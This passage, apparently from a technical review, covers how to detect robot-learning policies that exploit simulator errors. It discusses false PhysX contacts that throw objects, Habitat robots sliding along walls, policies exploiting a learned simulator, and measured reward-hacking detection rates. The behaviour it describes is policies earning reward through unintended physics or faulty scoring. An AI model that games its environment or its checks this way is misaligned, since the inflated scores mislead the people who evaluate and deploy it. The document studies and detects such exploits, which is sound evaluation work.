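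The timing of the change matters too. When Zhou and colleagues changed a value from the first step, some failures unrelated to contact errors also became successes, because the whole episode took a different course. Changing the value only a tenth of a second before the event keeps the episode identical up to that point.

### A false overlap of two centimetres

Most of the experiments used RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on the PhysX physics engine, and LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video along with the robot's actions. On five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers or stacking bowls, LingBot-VA failed 44 times. In 40 of these failures the engine threw an object, including the can that flew out of its basket at 22 metres per second. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which know the exact position of every object, failed the same way, so the throws were not a weakness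 of the learned policy.

In the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres at the moment of the throw. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. The error came from the collision code, which uses small triangles to find the distance between two shapes and discards any below a fixed threshold as too thin to be reliable. The threshold doesn't scale with the size of the objects, so even a triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres at a right angle falls below it. The code could then return the wrong closest points and report a gap as a deep overlap. With the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, all 20 false contacts that the researchers had traced disappeared, and four real ones kept their depth.

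The researchers also ran a stress test without a robot, placing the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of them with a real overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres. The can was thrown in 91% of cases in PhysX with RoboTwin's settings and in 5% in MuJoCo with its default settings. The results depended on the settings as well as the engine. Shortening MuJoCo's time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised its figure to 42%. In Bullet, a third engine, the can left a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default and at 10 metres per second with a stronger correction.

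The table compares the PhysX stress test with controlled replays of LingBot-VA's failures. A rescued failure is one that passes the benchmark's check after the change.

| Change | Cans thrown in the stress test | Can failures rescued | Can's median peak speed in replays | Failures rescued when stacking three bowls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s | 7 of 12 |
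| Contact detection distance cut from 10 to 1 mm | Not tested | 19 of 21 | 0.9 m/s | 4 of 12 |
| Object mass raised to 100 g | 90% | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s | 5 of 12 |
| More solver iterations | 90% | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s | 4 of 12 |

In the stress test, adding solver iterations raised the can's median exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second. Extra iterations don't help when the engine still corrects for a deep overlap in one step.

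### When sensitivity to mass has a numerical cause

Making the can ten times heavier turned two thirds of the failures into successes. The effect was similar when LingBot-VA reran the can task from the start. The policy's success rate rose from 74.4% with the original 10-gram can to 95.6% with a 100-gram one, over 90 episodes each. An evaluator who saw only this result would probably conclude that the policy handles light objects badly.

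The other experiments suggest that the collision code causes the throws. In the stress test, the heavier can flew out almost as often as the lighter one, so extra mass doesn't prevent a throw once there is a deep overlap. The extra mass probably helps by changing the can's motion just enough that the false overlap never appears. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting the can's position with the same numbers removed the throw in 6 of 9 episodes. This changes nothing physical but clears some stored collision data. When they ran LingBot-VA with the original light can in an engine with the smaller threshold, it succeeded in all 20 episodes, compared with 15 of 20 in the released engine.

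A controlled replay should include at least one change that ought to make no difference, such as rewriting the position. If that change turns as many failures into successes as changing the mass does, the mass itself is probably not the reason.

A mass sweep can also introduce a solver error. In another of the study's tests, a heavy cube landed on a light one. In PhysX, the cubes overlapped by 32 millimetres and the light one then shot out at 63 metres per second, while in MuJoCo no cube moved faster than about 3 metres per second. The smaller threshold made no difference because the cubes really did overlap. An evaluator who makes one object 100 times heavier and sees the policy fail should check for such events before blaming the policy.

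### When the change disturbs the task

Limiting the separation speed worked well in short replays, but results were mixed when Zhou and colleagues kept the limit on throughout new rollouts. LingBot-VA improved from 67 to 81 successes out of 90 on the can task, and it succeeded in all 20 episodes of both bowl-stacking tasks. But on the task of putting various objects into a basket, it dropped from 18 to 10 successes out of 20, even though only two of the original episodes had contained a throw. A second model, HyVLA, dropped from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22 on the same task.

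The researchers say that keeping the limit enabled changes the task, but they don't explain how. The limit may interfere with grasping. Unity is a game engine that uses PhysX, and according to its manual page *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, too low a limit can keep the engine from separating overlapping bodies at all. A gripper that squeezes an object keeps causing small overlaps, and if the engine removes them too slowly, the object might sink into the fingers or stick to them. Checking the contact records from the failed episodes would show whether this happened.

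In a sweep, a drop in performance after a solver change is therefore weak evidence of an exploit by itself. The policy may have lost a false advantage, or the new setting may have made ordinary contacts worse. Zhou and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in their replays by limiting only the thrown object, and only from 0.1 seconds before the event to 0.2 seconds after it. They also applied the same short limit when the gripper first touched an object in 133 episodes without a throw, and none of the outcomes changed.

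Correcting the threshold worked better than any limit. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the released engine, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The researchers also ranked five models in both engines and on a real robot. The rank correlation with the real results was 0.40 for the released engine and 0.97 for the repaired one. This improvement is encouraging, but the researchers ran only 30 real-robot trials per model, on three tasks that only partly matched the simulated ones.

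### False physics in successful episodes

In these experiments the contact error mostly hurt the policy, whereas an exploit needs an error that helps. Zhou and colleagues also found errors that could help in RoboLab, another of the five benchmarks, where objects sometimes stuck to a gripper that was already open. Their rule for finding such cases flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and about half of the 20 they checked by eye showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. Only five of the flagged episodes succeeded, so the error did little to raise the scores of the two models tested. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator might learn to carry objects without gripping them.

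Throws could also help by accident, because a can that flew up sometimes landed back in the basket. Of LingBot-VA's 19 successes that contained a throw, 10 turned into failures when the researchers replayed them with the short limit. An evaluator looking for exploits could likewise replay successes with the suspected error removed and see which ones fail.

A failed replay doesn't prove that the success depended on the error, because the robot repeats its recorded movements and can't react. If the can ends up a few centimetres from its original position, the gripper may miss it, even though the policy would have seen the can and adjusted. When Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the repaired engine, 27 of 197 successes without any flagged throw also failed, because the new threshold slightly changed ordinary grasps. Running the policy again in the repaired engine lets it react,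 but the episode no longer matches the recording step by step.

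## Telling a simulator exploit from ordinary brittleness

When a frozen policy's performance collapses in a sweep, or a replayed success turns into a failure, the policy depended on something that the change removed. The evaluator still has to find out whether that thing is present in the real world.

A narrow tolerance band doesn't show whether a policy exploits the simulator or is merely brittle. Suppose a walker succeeds only within 3% of the nominal friction. It may depend on a false push from the floor that comes at the right moment only in that range. But the walker was trained at a single friction value, so a valid gait could have become just as finely tuned. The fast controller that failed at 10 milliseconds of latency had a narrow band even though its physics were sound. A wide band doesn't rule out an exploit either, because a walker that accelerates faster than friction allows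 can still succeed across a wide range of parameter values.

A narrow band may be only weak evidence of an exploit. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten failing policies exploits the simulator, and that 90% of exploiting policies and 60% of brittle ones have narrow bands. Finding a narrow band then raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to only 14%. Five other tests can raise or lower that probability, but some take much more work than others, and each can give the wrong answer.

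### Training a reference policy at the changed setting

The evaluator can train a reference policy at the setting where the frozen policy failed. If the reference policy succeeds, the task is still possible there, as with the agents trained under delay. If it fails too, the evaluator has to check whether the physics explains the failure. A drone is expected to fail once its weight exceeds its thrust. But a walker should still be able to walk when the evaluator halves the time step, and if no policy can, success at the nominal setting probably relied on the coarser step.

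Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, used reference policies on two simple tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Pendulum (swinging up a pole and holding it upright). For each task, they drew 64 pole lengths and trained a specialist policy for each length, plus one general policy on all 64 lengths that could not observe the length. On CartPole, the specialists earned at least 30 points more on average than the general policy, which completed about 40% fewer episodes. Training a single general policy takes much less compute, but using it as the reference on CartPole would have made the task look harder than it is.

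The main burden is training time. The five-parameter sweep described earlier has 40 changed settings, so five training runs at each would total 200. An evaluator can avoid most of these runs by training reference policies only at the nominal setting and at one or two settings where the frozen policy collapses.

The test can mislead because the reference policy learns in the same simulator and may find its own exploit. In Pham's drawer task, freshly trained policies reached 100% on all three faulty drawers. An evaluator who used them as reference policies would have concluded that the task was equally possible with every drawer and missed the faults.

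### Splitting a performance drop

Reference policies also make it possible to divide a drop in performance into two parts. Let J*(ξ) be the highest return that any policy could earn in the simulator at setting ξ. The gap between this and the return of the policy under test is

G(ξ) = J*(ξ) − J(π, ξ)

Benjamins and colleagues call its average over many settings the optimality gap. Since J(π, ξ) = J*(ξ) − G(ξ) at every setting, subtracting the return at ξ from the return at ξ₀ gives

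J(π, ξ₀) − J(π, ξ) = [ J*(ξ₀) − J*(ξ) ] + [ G(ξ) − G(ξ₀) ]

The bracket with J* is the task term, which is how much the best achievable return has fallen. The bracket with G is the policy term, which is how much the gap between the frozen policy's return and the best achievable return has grown.

A large task term is normal when the change makes the task harder, as a heavy load does. It suggests an exploit when the change should hardly matter physically, because J*(ξ₀) is the best return in the simulator and includes any return gained from false physics. A large policy term means that the frozen policy does poorly in a setting where another policy could do well, which is a sign of brittleness.

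An exploiting policy can also have a large policy term. Suppose a walker earns 3,000 with the help of a false push, but only 500 at half the time step, where the push disappears. If the best gait that doesn't use the push earns 2,000 at either time step, the task term is 1,000 and the policy term is 1,500. If that gait earns 2,900 instead, the task term falls to 100 and the policy term rises to 2,400, as it might for a brittle walker.

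Swapping the policies can help distinguish an exploit from brittleness without more training. The evaluator runs the reference policy, which was trained at the finer time step, at the coarser nominal step. If it works at both steps while the original policy works only at the coarser one, the original policy probably relies on the coarser step. The same result is weaker evidence when the test changes a physical parameter, since a gait learned on a slippery floor will often work on a rough one too.

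J* is known exactly only in very simple tasks. Benjamins and colleagues point out that a specialist policy may not reach the best possible performance and that the estimate depends on how many settings the evaluator samples. If the reference policies fall short of J* by e₀ at the nominal setting and by e at the changed one, the estimated task term is too large by e − e₀ and the estimated policy term is too small by the same amount. Engineers usually tune training for the nominal setting, so e is often larger than e₀, which exaggerates the evidence for an exploit. Equal training and tuning effort at both settings reduces this bias. The estimate of J* should never be lower than the frozen policy's return.

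*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the gap differently, as the difference in performance between a policy and the single policy that does best on average over all random simulator settings. It estimates this difference from samples because the exact value can't be computed. This definition is suitable for judging whether a policy will transfer to a real robot, but in a search for exploits, the average could hide the one setting where performance collapses.

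*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) divides the policy's average value by the best value, because the difference between them depends on the scale of the reward. Like retention, this ratio fails when returns are negative, as they always are in Pendulum. An evaluator can remove the scale and keep the split by dividing both terms by the total drop.

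### Refining the time step and the solver

In another test, the evaluator keeps every physical parameter fixed and makes the numerical settings more accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that smaller time steps and higher-order integrators generally improve accuracy but take more computing time. A valid behavior should give nearly the same result at the nominal time step, half of it and a quarter of it. If performance keeps changing as the step shrinks, as the height of the bouncing body does, the policy depends on the integration error.

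This requires no training. Halving the step roughly doubles the computing time, so adding the two finer steps takes about six times as long as the nominal run. The evaluator should compare average results, since two contact-rich episodes can diverge after a tiny change even if the policy is sound.

Everything the simulator counts in steps also needs adjusting. A latency buffer of four 5-millisecond steps has to become eight 2.5-millisecond steps, and the control period, episode length and any per-step reward need rescaling too.

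Benjamins and colleagues trained a policy on the default version of Pendulum, then scaled one parameter at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. The policy was very sensitive to the time step, even though the task involves no contact between objects. But in the standard version of Pendulum, the policy makes one decision per time step and an episode has 200 steps. At a tenth of the default step of 0.05 seconds, an episode lasts one second instead of ten, which is less than the pendulum needs to swing back and forth once. Any policy would do badly in that time, so the result is not evidence of an exploit.

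The test can also miss an exploit, because refining the numerics only brings a simulation closer to its own equations. The rule that let the hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes was part of the game's design, so surfing would work at any time step. The false overlaps in PhysX came from a fixed threshold in the collision code, which a finer time step doesn't change.

### Checking physical limits

A behavior that breaks a law of physics needs no comparison with another policy. The friction limit on acceleration is one such check, and energy provides another. If nothing outside pushes the robot, its energy can grow only by the work its motors do:

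E(t₂) − E(t₁) ≤ ∫ Σ τᵢ·ωᵢ dt

E is the total kinetic, gravitational and spring energy of the robot and whatever it carries. The power delivered by motor i is τᵢ·ωᵢ, its torque times its speed. Friction and damping can only make the left side smaller. A walker that repeatedly gains more energy than its motors supply must be getting the rest from the simulator. Small violations occur in any simulation, so the evaluator should first measure how large they are for an ordinary robot doing a simple task.

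The same reasoning applies to objects. In the episode that Zhou and colleagues traced, the can that flew out of the basket gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift a 10-gram can about 25 metres, while no part of the robot touched it. To find such events automatically, they keep an event only if the object's top speed just after a contact is more than 1.5 times the speed of free fall, √(2·g·Δz), for the height Δz it has dropped. For a 5-centimetre drop, the threshold is about 1.5 metres per second. They also discard events in which the robot moved the object indirectly, for instance by shoving the basket that contained it.

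Recording adds the most overhead. In one of the simulators, logging every contact added between 7.5 and 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each 4-millisecond physics step.

A check of this kind raises a false alarm when it leaves out a legitimate force. Five robotics engineers reviewed the flagged events on the can task and judged 37 of 40 physically implausible. The same thresholds were far less reliable on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where reviewers confirmed only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked. Exploits can also stay within every limit. A small false push may add less energy than the evaluator's margin for error. False damping, which could help a robot land a jump, removes energy and so never violates the inequality.

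### Comparing the band with the plausible range

The walker in the earlier sweep kept at least 80% of its performance down to a friction coefficient of 0.72, but the plausible range was 0.6 to 1.0. If all values in that range are equally likely, the walker falls below 80% on 30% of real floors. This matters for deployment whatever the cause, but by itself it doesn't show whether the cause is a simulator exploit or ordinary brittleness.

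Comparing the tolerance band with the parameter's plausible range is more informative after a test on the real robot. If the band covers the whole range and the robot still fails, brittleness to that parameter can't be the explanation. An exploit becomes more likely, as does an effect the simulator leaves out, such as a bending link or a weak battery. If the evaluator varied only one parameter at a time, the policy could still be sensitive to a combination of them.

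The sweep has already produced the band, so the remaining work is measuring the robot and its surroundings. Poor measurements make the test misleading, and a range measured on a new robot may be too narrow a year later. The simulator may be unable to run at any realistic contact stiffness, which would leave no plausible range to compare the band with.

### Removing one suspect event

Controlled replay is the only one of the five tests that links a particular success to a particular moment. In Zhou and colleagues' replays, the short speed limit turned 10 of the 19 suspect successes into failures and changed the outcome of none of the 133 control episodes. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. One limitation of the test is that a replayed robot can't react to the change.

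LingBot-VA, the model in these experiments, succeeded in 83.1% of the episodes on the five container tasks. Counting the 19 suspect successes as failures lowers the rate to 75.8%. If the detector found every case, this kind of error inflated the score by at most 7.3 percentage points.

The test requires an engine that reproduces an episode exactly, and a replay from the beginning takes about as long as the original episode. It also requires a single event that the evaluator can remove. The bouncing body has no such event, because it gains 1% of its energy at every step of every contact. Refining the time step is the better test for exploits like this.

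### What the shape of a profile suggests

An evaluator can use the sensitivity profile to choose a test before committing to reference policies or replays. Each profile shape in the table has at least one explanation that involves false physics and at least one that does not.

| Shape | Possible exploit | Explanation without an exploit | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak at the nominal setting | An error helps only with exact timing or force | Training tuned a valid behavior to one setting | Halve the time step |
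| Cliff | The change switches an error off | The task becomes impossible | Calculate the limit or train a reference policy |
| One-sided fall | The error shrinks in that direction | The task gets harder in that direction | Compare the direction with the physics |
| Several separate peaks | An error comes and goes as the parameter changes | Different gaits suit different values, or the result is noise | Rerun with new seeds and compare the behavior |
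| Flat | The error is present at every value | The policy is robust, or the parameter has no effect | Test a value at which the task should be impossible |

Pendulum has a cliff with an innocent explanation. The simulator caps the pendulum's speed, and Benjamins and colleagues found that their policy did poorly when the cap was below 70% of its default and abruptly better from there on. In the standard version, the default cap is 8 radians per second. The motor can accelerate the pendulum by 6 radians per second squared, and at an angle θ from hanging straight down, gravity slows it by 15·sin θ. Gravity is stronger than the motor between θ = 0.41 and θ = 2.73, so the pendulum has to enter this stretch with a speed v that satisfies

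v²/2 ≥ ∫ (15·sin θ − 6) dθ ≈ 13.6

This gives about 5.2 radians per second, or 65% of the default cap. The tested values were 10 percentage points apart. No policy can raise a pendulum from hanging at 60%, but it is possible at 70%, so the physics of the task explains the sharp drop in performance between those values.

Performance changed more gradually with the pendulum's length, and the policy had difficulty with both very short and very long pendulums. This is the usual pattern for a policy that has learned how hard to push at one length and pushes too hard or too gently at others.

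Separate peaks can come from the way a simulator checks for collisions. Suppose a small ball moves 2 centimetres between checks, and the ball and the wall together are 1 centimetre thick. The ball then passes through the wall about half the time, depending on where it is at each check. A slight change in the ball's mass alters its speed and shifts those positions. A policy that benefits from balls passing through the wall would then succeed at some masses and fail at others, in a pattern that real physics could not explain.

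Performance that improves as the task gets harder deserves attention first, though the table doesn't include this profile. A robot that runs faster with a heavier torso may just be gripping the ground better. If the friction limit and the energy balance don't explain the improvement, the evaluator should suspect that the policy is exploiting the simulator.

### Exploits that a physical sweep misses

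A sweep can miss simulator errors that are present at every value it tests, such as the movement rule behind box surfing. It can also miss errors when it multiplies default values. In the robot description format that ROS uses, joint damping and joint friction default to zero, so scaling them by any factor leaves them at zero. A policy that relies on a drawer sliding without damping or friction would pass such a sweep. The evaluator has to add damping instead of multiplying it.

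Similarly, changing physical parameters can fail to expose errors in geometry. Changing a ramp's friction, for example, might not close the gap in the collision check that let the hide-and-seek agents push the ramp through a wall. But a policy doesn't necessarily benefit from a geometric error. In LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states place an object inside the floor or the table, up to 38 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushes these objects out before the policy acts. The model π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began from these states and 94.8% of the others, so the error made hardly any difference to the score.

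A sweep of physical parameters does not reveal errors in the scoring. Benchmarks use a short script to decide whether an episode counts as a success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) corrects faulty scripts and rescores the same recorded episodes. For four policies on the RoboTwin benchmark, between 3.3% and 6.2% of the recorded successes were failures under the corrected scripts. These are not simulator exploits in the strict sense, because the physics may be correct. But a policy could learn to satisfy a faulty script without doing the task, and a sweep that uses the same script would record a success at every setting where the trick works.

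Policies that adapt during an episode are harder to test. Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy which ignores the physical setting isn't guaranteed to be optimal in every setting, so training across several settings favors policies that can infer which setting they are in. Such a policy might use a false push where it works and walk normally elsewhere. Its profile would be nearly flat, with perhaps a small bump near the nominal setting. The switch should appear in the logs as a sudden change in gait. An evaluator can also change the parameter mid-episode, after the policy has adapted, and measure how well it performs without the push. This exploit is less worrying than most if the policy falls back on a valid gait, but the policy's nominal score still overstates what the real robot can do.

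### A learned simulator with nothing to sweep

A neural network that has learned to predict a robot's motion has no mass or friction setting for an evaluator to change. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Joyjeet Singh, November 2026) examines such a network for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the network predicts 45 numbers that describe the robot's body and joints.

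Singh trained policies inside the network that the system's developers had released and inside three networks rebuilt from their recording of flawless walking. All the policies then ran in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. Inside their own networks, the policies from the rebuilt versions earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while the policy from the released network earned only 2.07. In MuJoCo the ranking reversed. The policy with the lowest return fell in 10% of episodes, and the other three fell in every one. (Two policies from the released network fell more often in the main experiment, in 37% of episodes on average.)

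Walking was clearly possible in the MuJoCo model, because the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. A policy that failed there could still just be brittle, but Singh also found two more specific signs of exploitation. The failed policies had moved into states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released network. And when Singh gave the rebuilt networks the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies could therefore behave in ways that would topple a real robot and still collect their reward. Singh calls this model exploitation, and the evidence supports the term, although none of it comes from real hardware.

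Some of the five tests have rough counterparts for a learned simulator. An evaluator can check whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds require, instead of checking a physical limit. Singh tested a score that included this check. The score's main component, averaged over recordings, ranked networks fairly well by their long-range accuracy, but the combined score did no better than chance as an alarm during a run. A network can predict an impossible future in which the angles and speeds agree perfectly.

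Slightly altering the network's weights is the closest equivalent to changing a numerical setting. In the released network, storing each weight with 16 bits left the prediction error unchanged, but using 8 bits tripled the error 100 steps ahead. An evaluator could run a frozen policy in the 16-bit copy and check whether its performance drops sharply. This might expose a policy that depends on a small quirk of the weights, but if the original network's training data contained no falls, the copy will be just as unable to predict them.

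Better predictions didn't guarantee better policies either. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released network on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them mostly failed to walk. Running a trusted policy inside each network was a more useful check. How well that policy followed its speed commands had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well newly trained policies walked in MuJoCo. The correlation was 0.84 for how closely the network's five parallel predictions agreed during the same runs.

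However, all the networks in this comparison descend from the released one, so the check may measure only how much each copy differs from it. It also requires a policy that the evaluator already trusts.

### Unknown detection rates

No published study appears to have measured how often a parameter sweep detects policies known to exploit a simulator, or how often it wrongly flags policies that are merely brittle. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behavior, but such a collection includes only behavior that somebody noticed.

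The closest figures come from *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), which tested six automatic detectors on games, navigation tasks and MuJoCo robots. Experts labeled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways, in 21.3% of them. The detectors together found 81.7% of these cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

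These rates don't apply to sweeps, because none of the six detectors changes the physics and the experts didn't label any policies as brittle. The detector meant for simulator glitches looks for episodes with unusually high or low scores, so it could easily miss a policy that uses the same glitch in every episode.

An experiment that measured the rates for sweeps could run as follows:

1. Add an error to a simulator that the researchers can switch off, such as an extra push whenever a foot sinks into the floor.
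2. Train several hundred policies, half of them with the error and half without.
3. Label a policy as exploiting if it fails with the error switched off and the logs show that the error supplied a large part of what it needed, such as a fifth of its forward momentum.
4. Label a policy as brittle if it trained without the error and fails after a small change in a physical parameter.
5. Select exploiting and brittle policies with similar nominal returns and similar tolerance bands.
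6. Give them to evaluators who don't know the labels, and count the exploits they find and the false alarms they raise.

The logs in the third step matter because a policy trained with the error might fail without it just because the policy is brittle. The labels also have to be independent of the tests. To avoid circular reasoning, Shihab and colleagues excluded from their accuracy figures another 13,091 episodes that only their own detectors had labeled.

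With 100 policies in each group, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, which is precise enough to compare the five tests. The researchers should include several kinds of error and withhold some while the tests are being developed, since evaluators could otherwise tune their thresholds to the errors they expect.

Artificial errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Zhou and colleagues identified a natural error in PhysX, a faulty collision threshold, and tested a repair. For comparison, researchers could train policies by reinforcement learning in the released engine, run them in the repaired one, and use the contact logs to label policies whose success depended on false overlaps.

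## A worked case: navigation robots that slide along walls

The best-documented case of exposing an exploit by changing one setting comes from Habitat, a simulator where virtual robots learn to navigate 3D scans of real buildings. By default, a robot that drives into a wall in Habitat slides along it, whereas many real robots have a bumper that makes them stop. Habitat has a setting that turns sliding on or off, and running a frozen policy both ways is a parameter sweep with two points.

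Habitat doesn't calculate the forces on the robot. It keeps a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits and moves the robot in steps, typically 25 centimetres forward or a turn on the spot. If a forward step would end inside a wall, Habitat moves the robot to a nearby free point instead. A robot that is touching a flat wall and drives into it at an angle θ to the wall therefore travels

d = 0.25·cos θ metres

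along the wall. At 30 degrees this is 22 centimetres, nearly a full step. With sliding off, the robot stays where it is.

Habitat's default sliding rule treats walls as frictionless, and switching it off gives them unlimited grip. Real walls fall between the two. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot without a bumper would scrape along a wall if it hit at less than about 63 degrees to the surface, but Habitat has no friction coefficient to vary. For a robot with a bumper, the only plausible setting is "off", so the nominal setting lies outside the plausible range, as zero latency does.

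A typical reward makes sliding worthwhile. In one of the studies below, the robot gains 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses 0.01 for every step, with no penalty for collisions. Suppose the way to the goal runs along a wall and the robot is touching it at an angle of 20 degrees. A sliding step makes 1.5 centimetres less progress than a step parallel to the wall, which reduces the reward by 0.015. Turning parallel to the wall first takes two steps of 10 degrees, which reduces the reward by 0.02.

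### Nine policies in simulation and on a real robot

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, discovered the sliding exploit while checking whether Habitat scores predict real performance. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory with cardboard obstacles in three different arrangements and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine policies, which differed in their sensors and training settings, on the same routes in simulation and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that stops when its bumper touches something. Each policy had to stop within 20 centimetres of a given point. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

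If policy i has a success rate of sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the real robot, the correlation between the two is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means that real success rises in a straight line with simulated success, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are of little use for predicting the real ones.

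With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition, the correlation was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues investigated and found that policies were taking shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.844.

The researchers found this setting by trying 22 combinations of sliding and artificial noise in the robot's movements. The noise was zero in both the competition setting and the best one, so the two correlations differ only in sliding. But with just nine policies, the 95% interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for the competition setting and 0.41 to 0.97 for the best one. Picking the best of 22 settings also probably inflates the higher correlation a little. Part of the rise may also come from a wider spread of scores,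 because small random differences decide the simulated ranking when nearly every policy scores close to 100%.

The study's other measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), has more spread. For one episode it is

SPL = S·ℓ* / max(ℓ, ℓ*)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ* is the length of the shortest route and ℓ the length of the robot's route. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end. If the robot slid around a corner during the step, that line passed through the obstacle, and the saved distance could make up for a detour elsewhere. The correlation for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875 with sliding off.

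Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding, but the SPL correlation calculated from the published averages also rises among the other six, from 0.61 to 0.92. Sliding apparently helped some policies that had never trained with it, so the switch did more than expose policies that had learned to exploit it. Kadian and colleagues also write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, yet the three that trained with it had an average SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. The six had also trained with movement noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, but the three clearly had real navigation skills.

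More recent work on robot arms shows how much such correlations vary. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies on a real arm and in three simulation benchmarks, and found average correlations of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects. A high correlation shows that a simulator ranks policies well, but an exploit that raises every policy's score by the same amount would not change the correlation.

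### Training with sliding, testing without it

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained policies under both rules, so their study provides the reference policies that the earlier one lacked. Their robot receives a photograph taken at the goal and must stop within 1 metre of that place. Of the two policies most relevant here, one is a small network that learns everything from the reward, including how to compare the photograph with the current camera image. The other, DEBiT, has a larger image-comparison network that was trained beforehand to estimate the relative position of two camera views and doesn't change during navigation training. The table gives success rates in buildings that neither policy had trained in.

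| Training | Sliding during the test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | On | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| With sliding | Off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Without sliding | Off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding, then fine-tuned without it | Off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

The small network looks almost as good as DEBiT when sliding is on in both training and testing, but it is 50 points worse when sliding is off in both. Published results for a small network of this kind had nearly matched DEBiT's, and Monaci and colleagues found that sliding was on in that network's code and off in DEBiT's.

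### Splitting the two drops

When sliding was switched off, the frozen small network lost 29.0 percentage points and DEBiT lost 31.0. We can use reference policies to split such a drop into a task term and a policy term. The task term is how much the best achievable result falls, and the policy term is how much further the frozen policy falls behind that best result. Every row of the next table except the last uses the frozen policy's own score as the best result with sliding on.

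| Frozen policy | Reference with sliding off | Task term | Policy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBiT | DEBiT trained without sliding (81.7%) | 8.8 | 22.2 |
| DEBiT | DEBiT after fine-tuning (79.6%) | 10.9 | 20.1 |
| Small network | Small network trained without sliding (31.7%) | 51.9 | −22.9 |
| Small network | Small network after fine-tuning (65.7%) | 17.9 | 11.1 |
| Small network | DEBiT, trained separately for each setting | 8.8 | 20.2 |

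The third row is invalid because the reference's 31.7% is well below the frozen network's 54.6%. An evaluator who overlooked the minus sign would conclude that navigation becomes nearly impossible without sliding. The reference scored poorly because training without sliding had worked badly for this network.

Fine-tuning gives a valid reference, but probably not the best one, since DEBiT does better at the same task in the same buildings. The last row uses DEBiT as the reference in both settings. The small network trails it by 6.9 points with sliding on and by 27.1 with sliding off. The fine-tuned reference is more useful for judging what the small network could still learn.

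Chance alone makes these figures uncertain. With 994 test episodes, the margin of error on DEBiT's task term of 8.8 is about 3 points either way. Training adds more uncertainty, as a version of DEBiT with a different memory size reached 83.7% without sliding instead of 81.7%.

For DEBiT, about 70% of the drop is in the policy term, so most of the performance it lost was still achievable without sliding. Because the nominal setting has the false physics, the policy term here measures habits that work only when the robot can slide along walls. In an ordinary sweep, a large policy term would point to brittleness. The task term measures the benefit of sliding that even a policy trained without sliding couldn't replace.

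Both policies, however, kept about two thirds of their success rate with sliding off. A policy that relied entirely on sliding would have kept almost none of it, so neither policy is simply an exploit. It makes more sense to measure how much of a policy's success depends on the false physics than to classify the policy as an exploit or not. For these two policies, that share is roughly a third. This is a net figure, since some episodes may have failed with sliding on and succeeded with it off.

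### Robots stuck far from the goal

The drop in the success rate doesn't show whether the robots failed because they tried to slide, so Monaci and colleagues sorted the failures into two groups. In one, the robot stopped too early, more than a metre from the goal, and in the other it used up its 1,000 steps. The small network trained with sliding mostly ran out of steps when sliding was off, usually far from the goal, because the robot had got stuck. DEBiT showed a similar pattern. The small network trained without sliding mostly stopped too early, which suggests that it had trouble recognizing the goal.

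This is what we would expect from a policy that relies on sliding. If the policy had only become worse at comparing images, more of its failures should have been stops in the wrong place. Monaci and colleagues call sliding the likely reason, and contact logs from the same episodes could confirm it.

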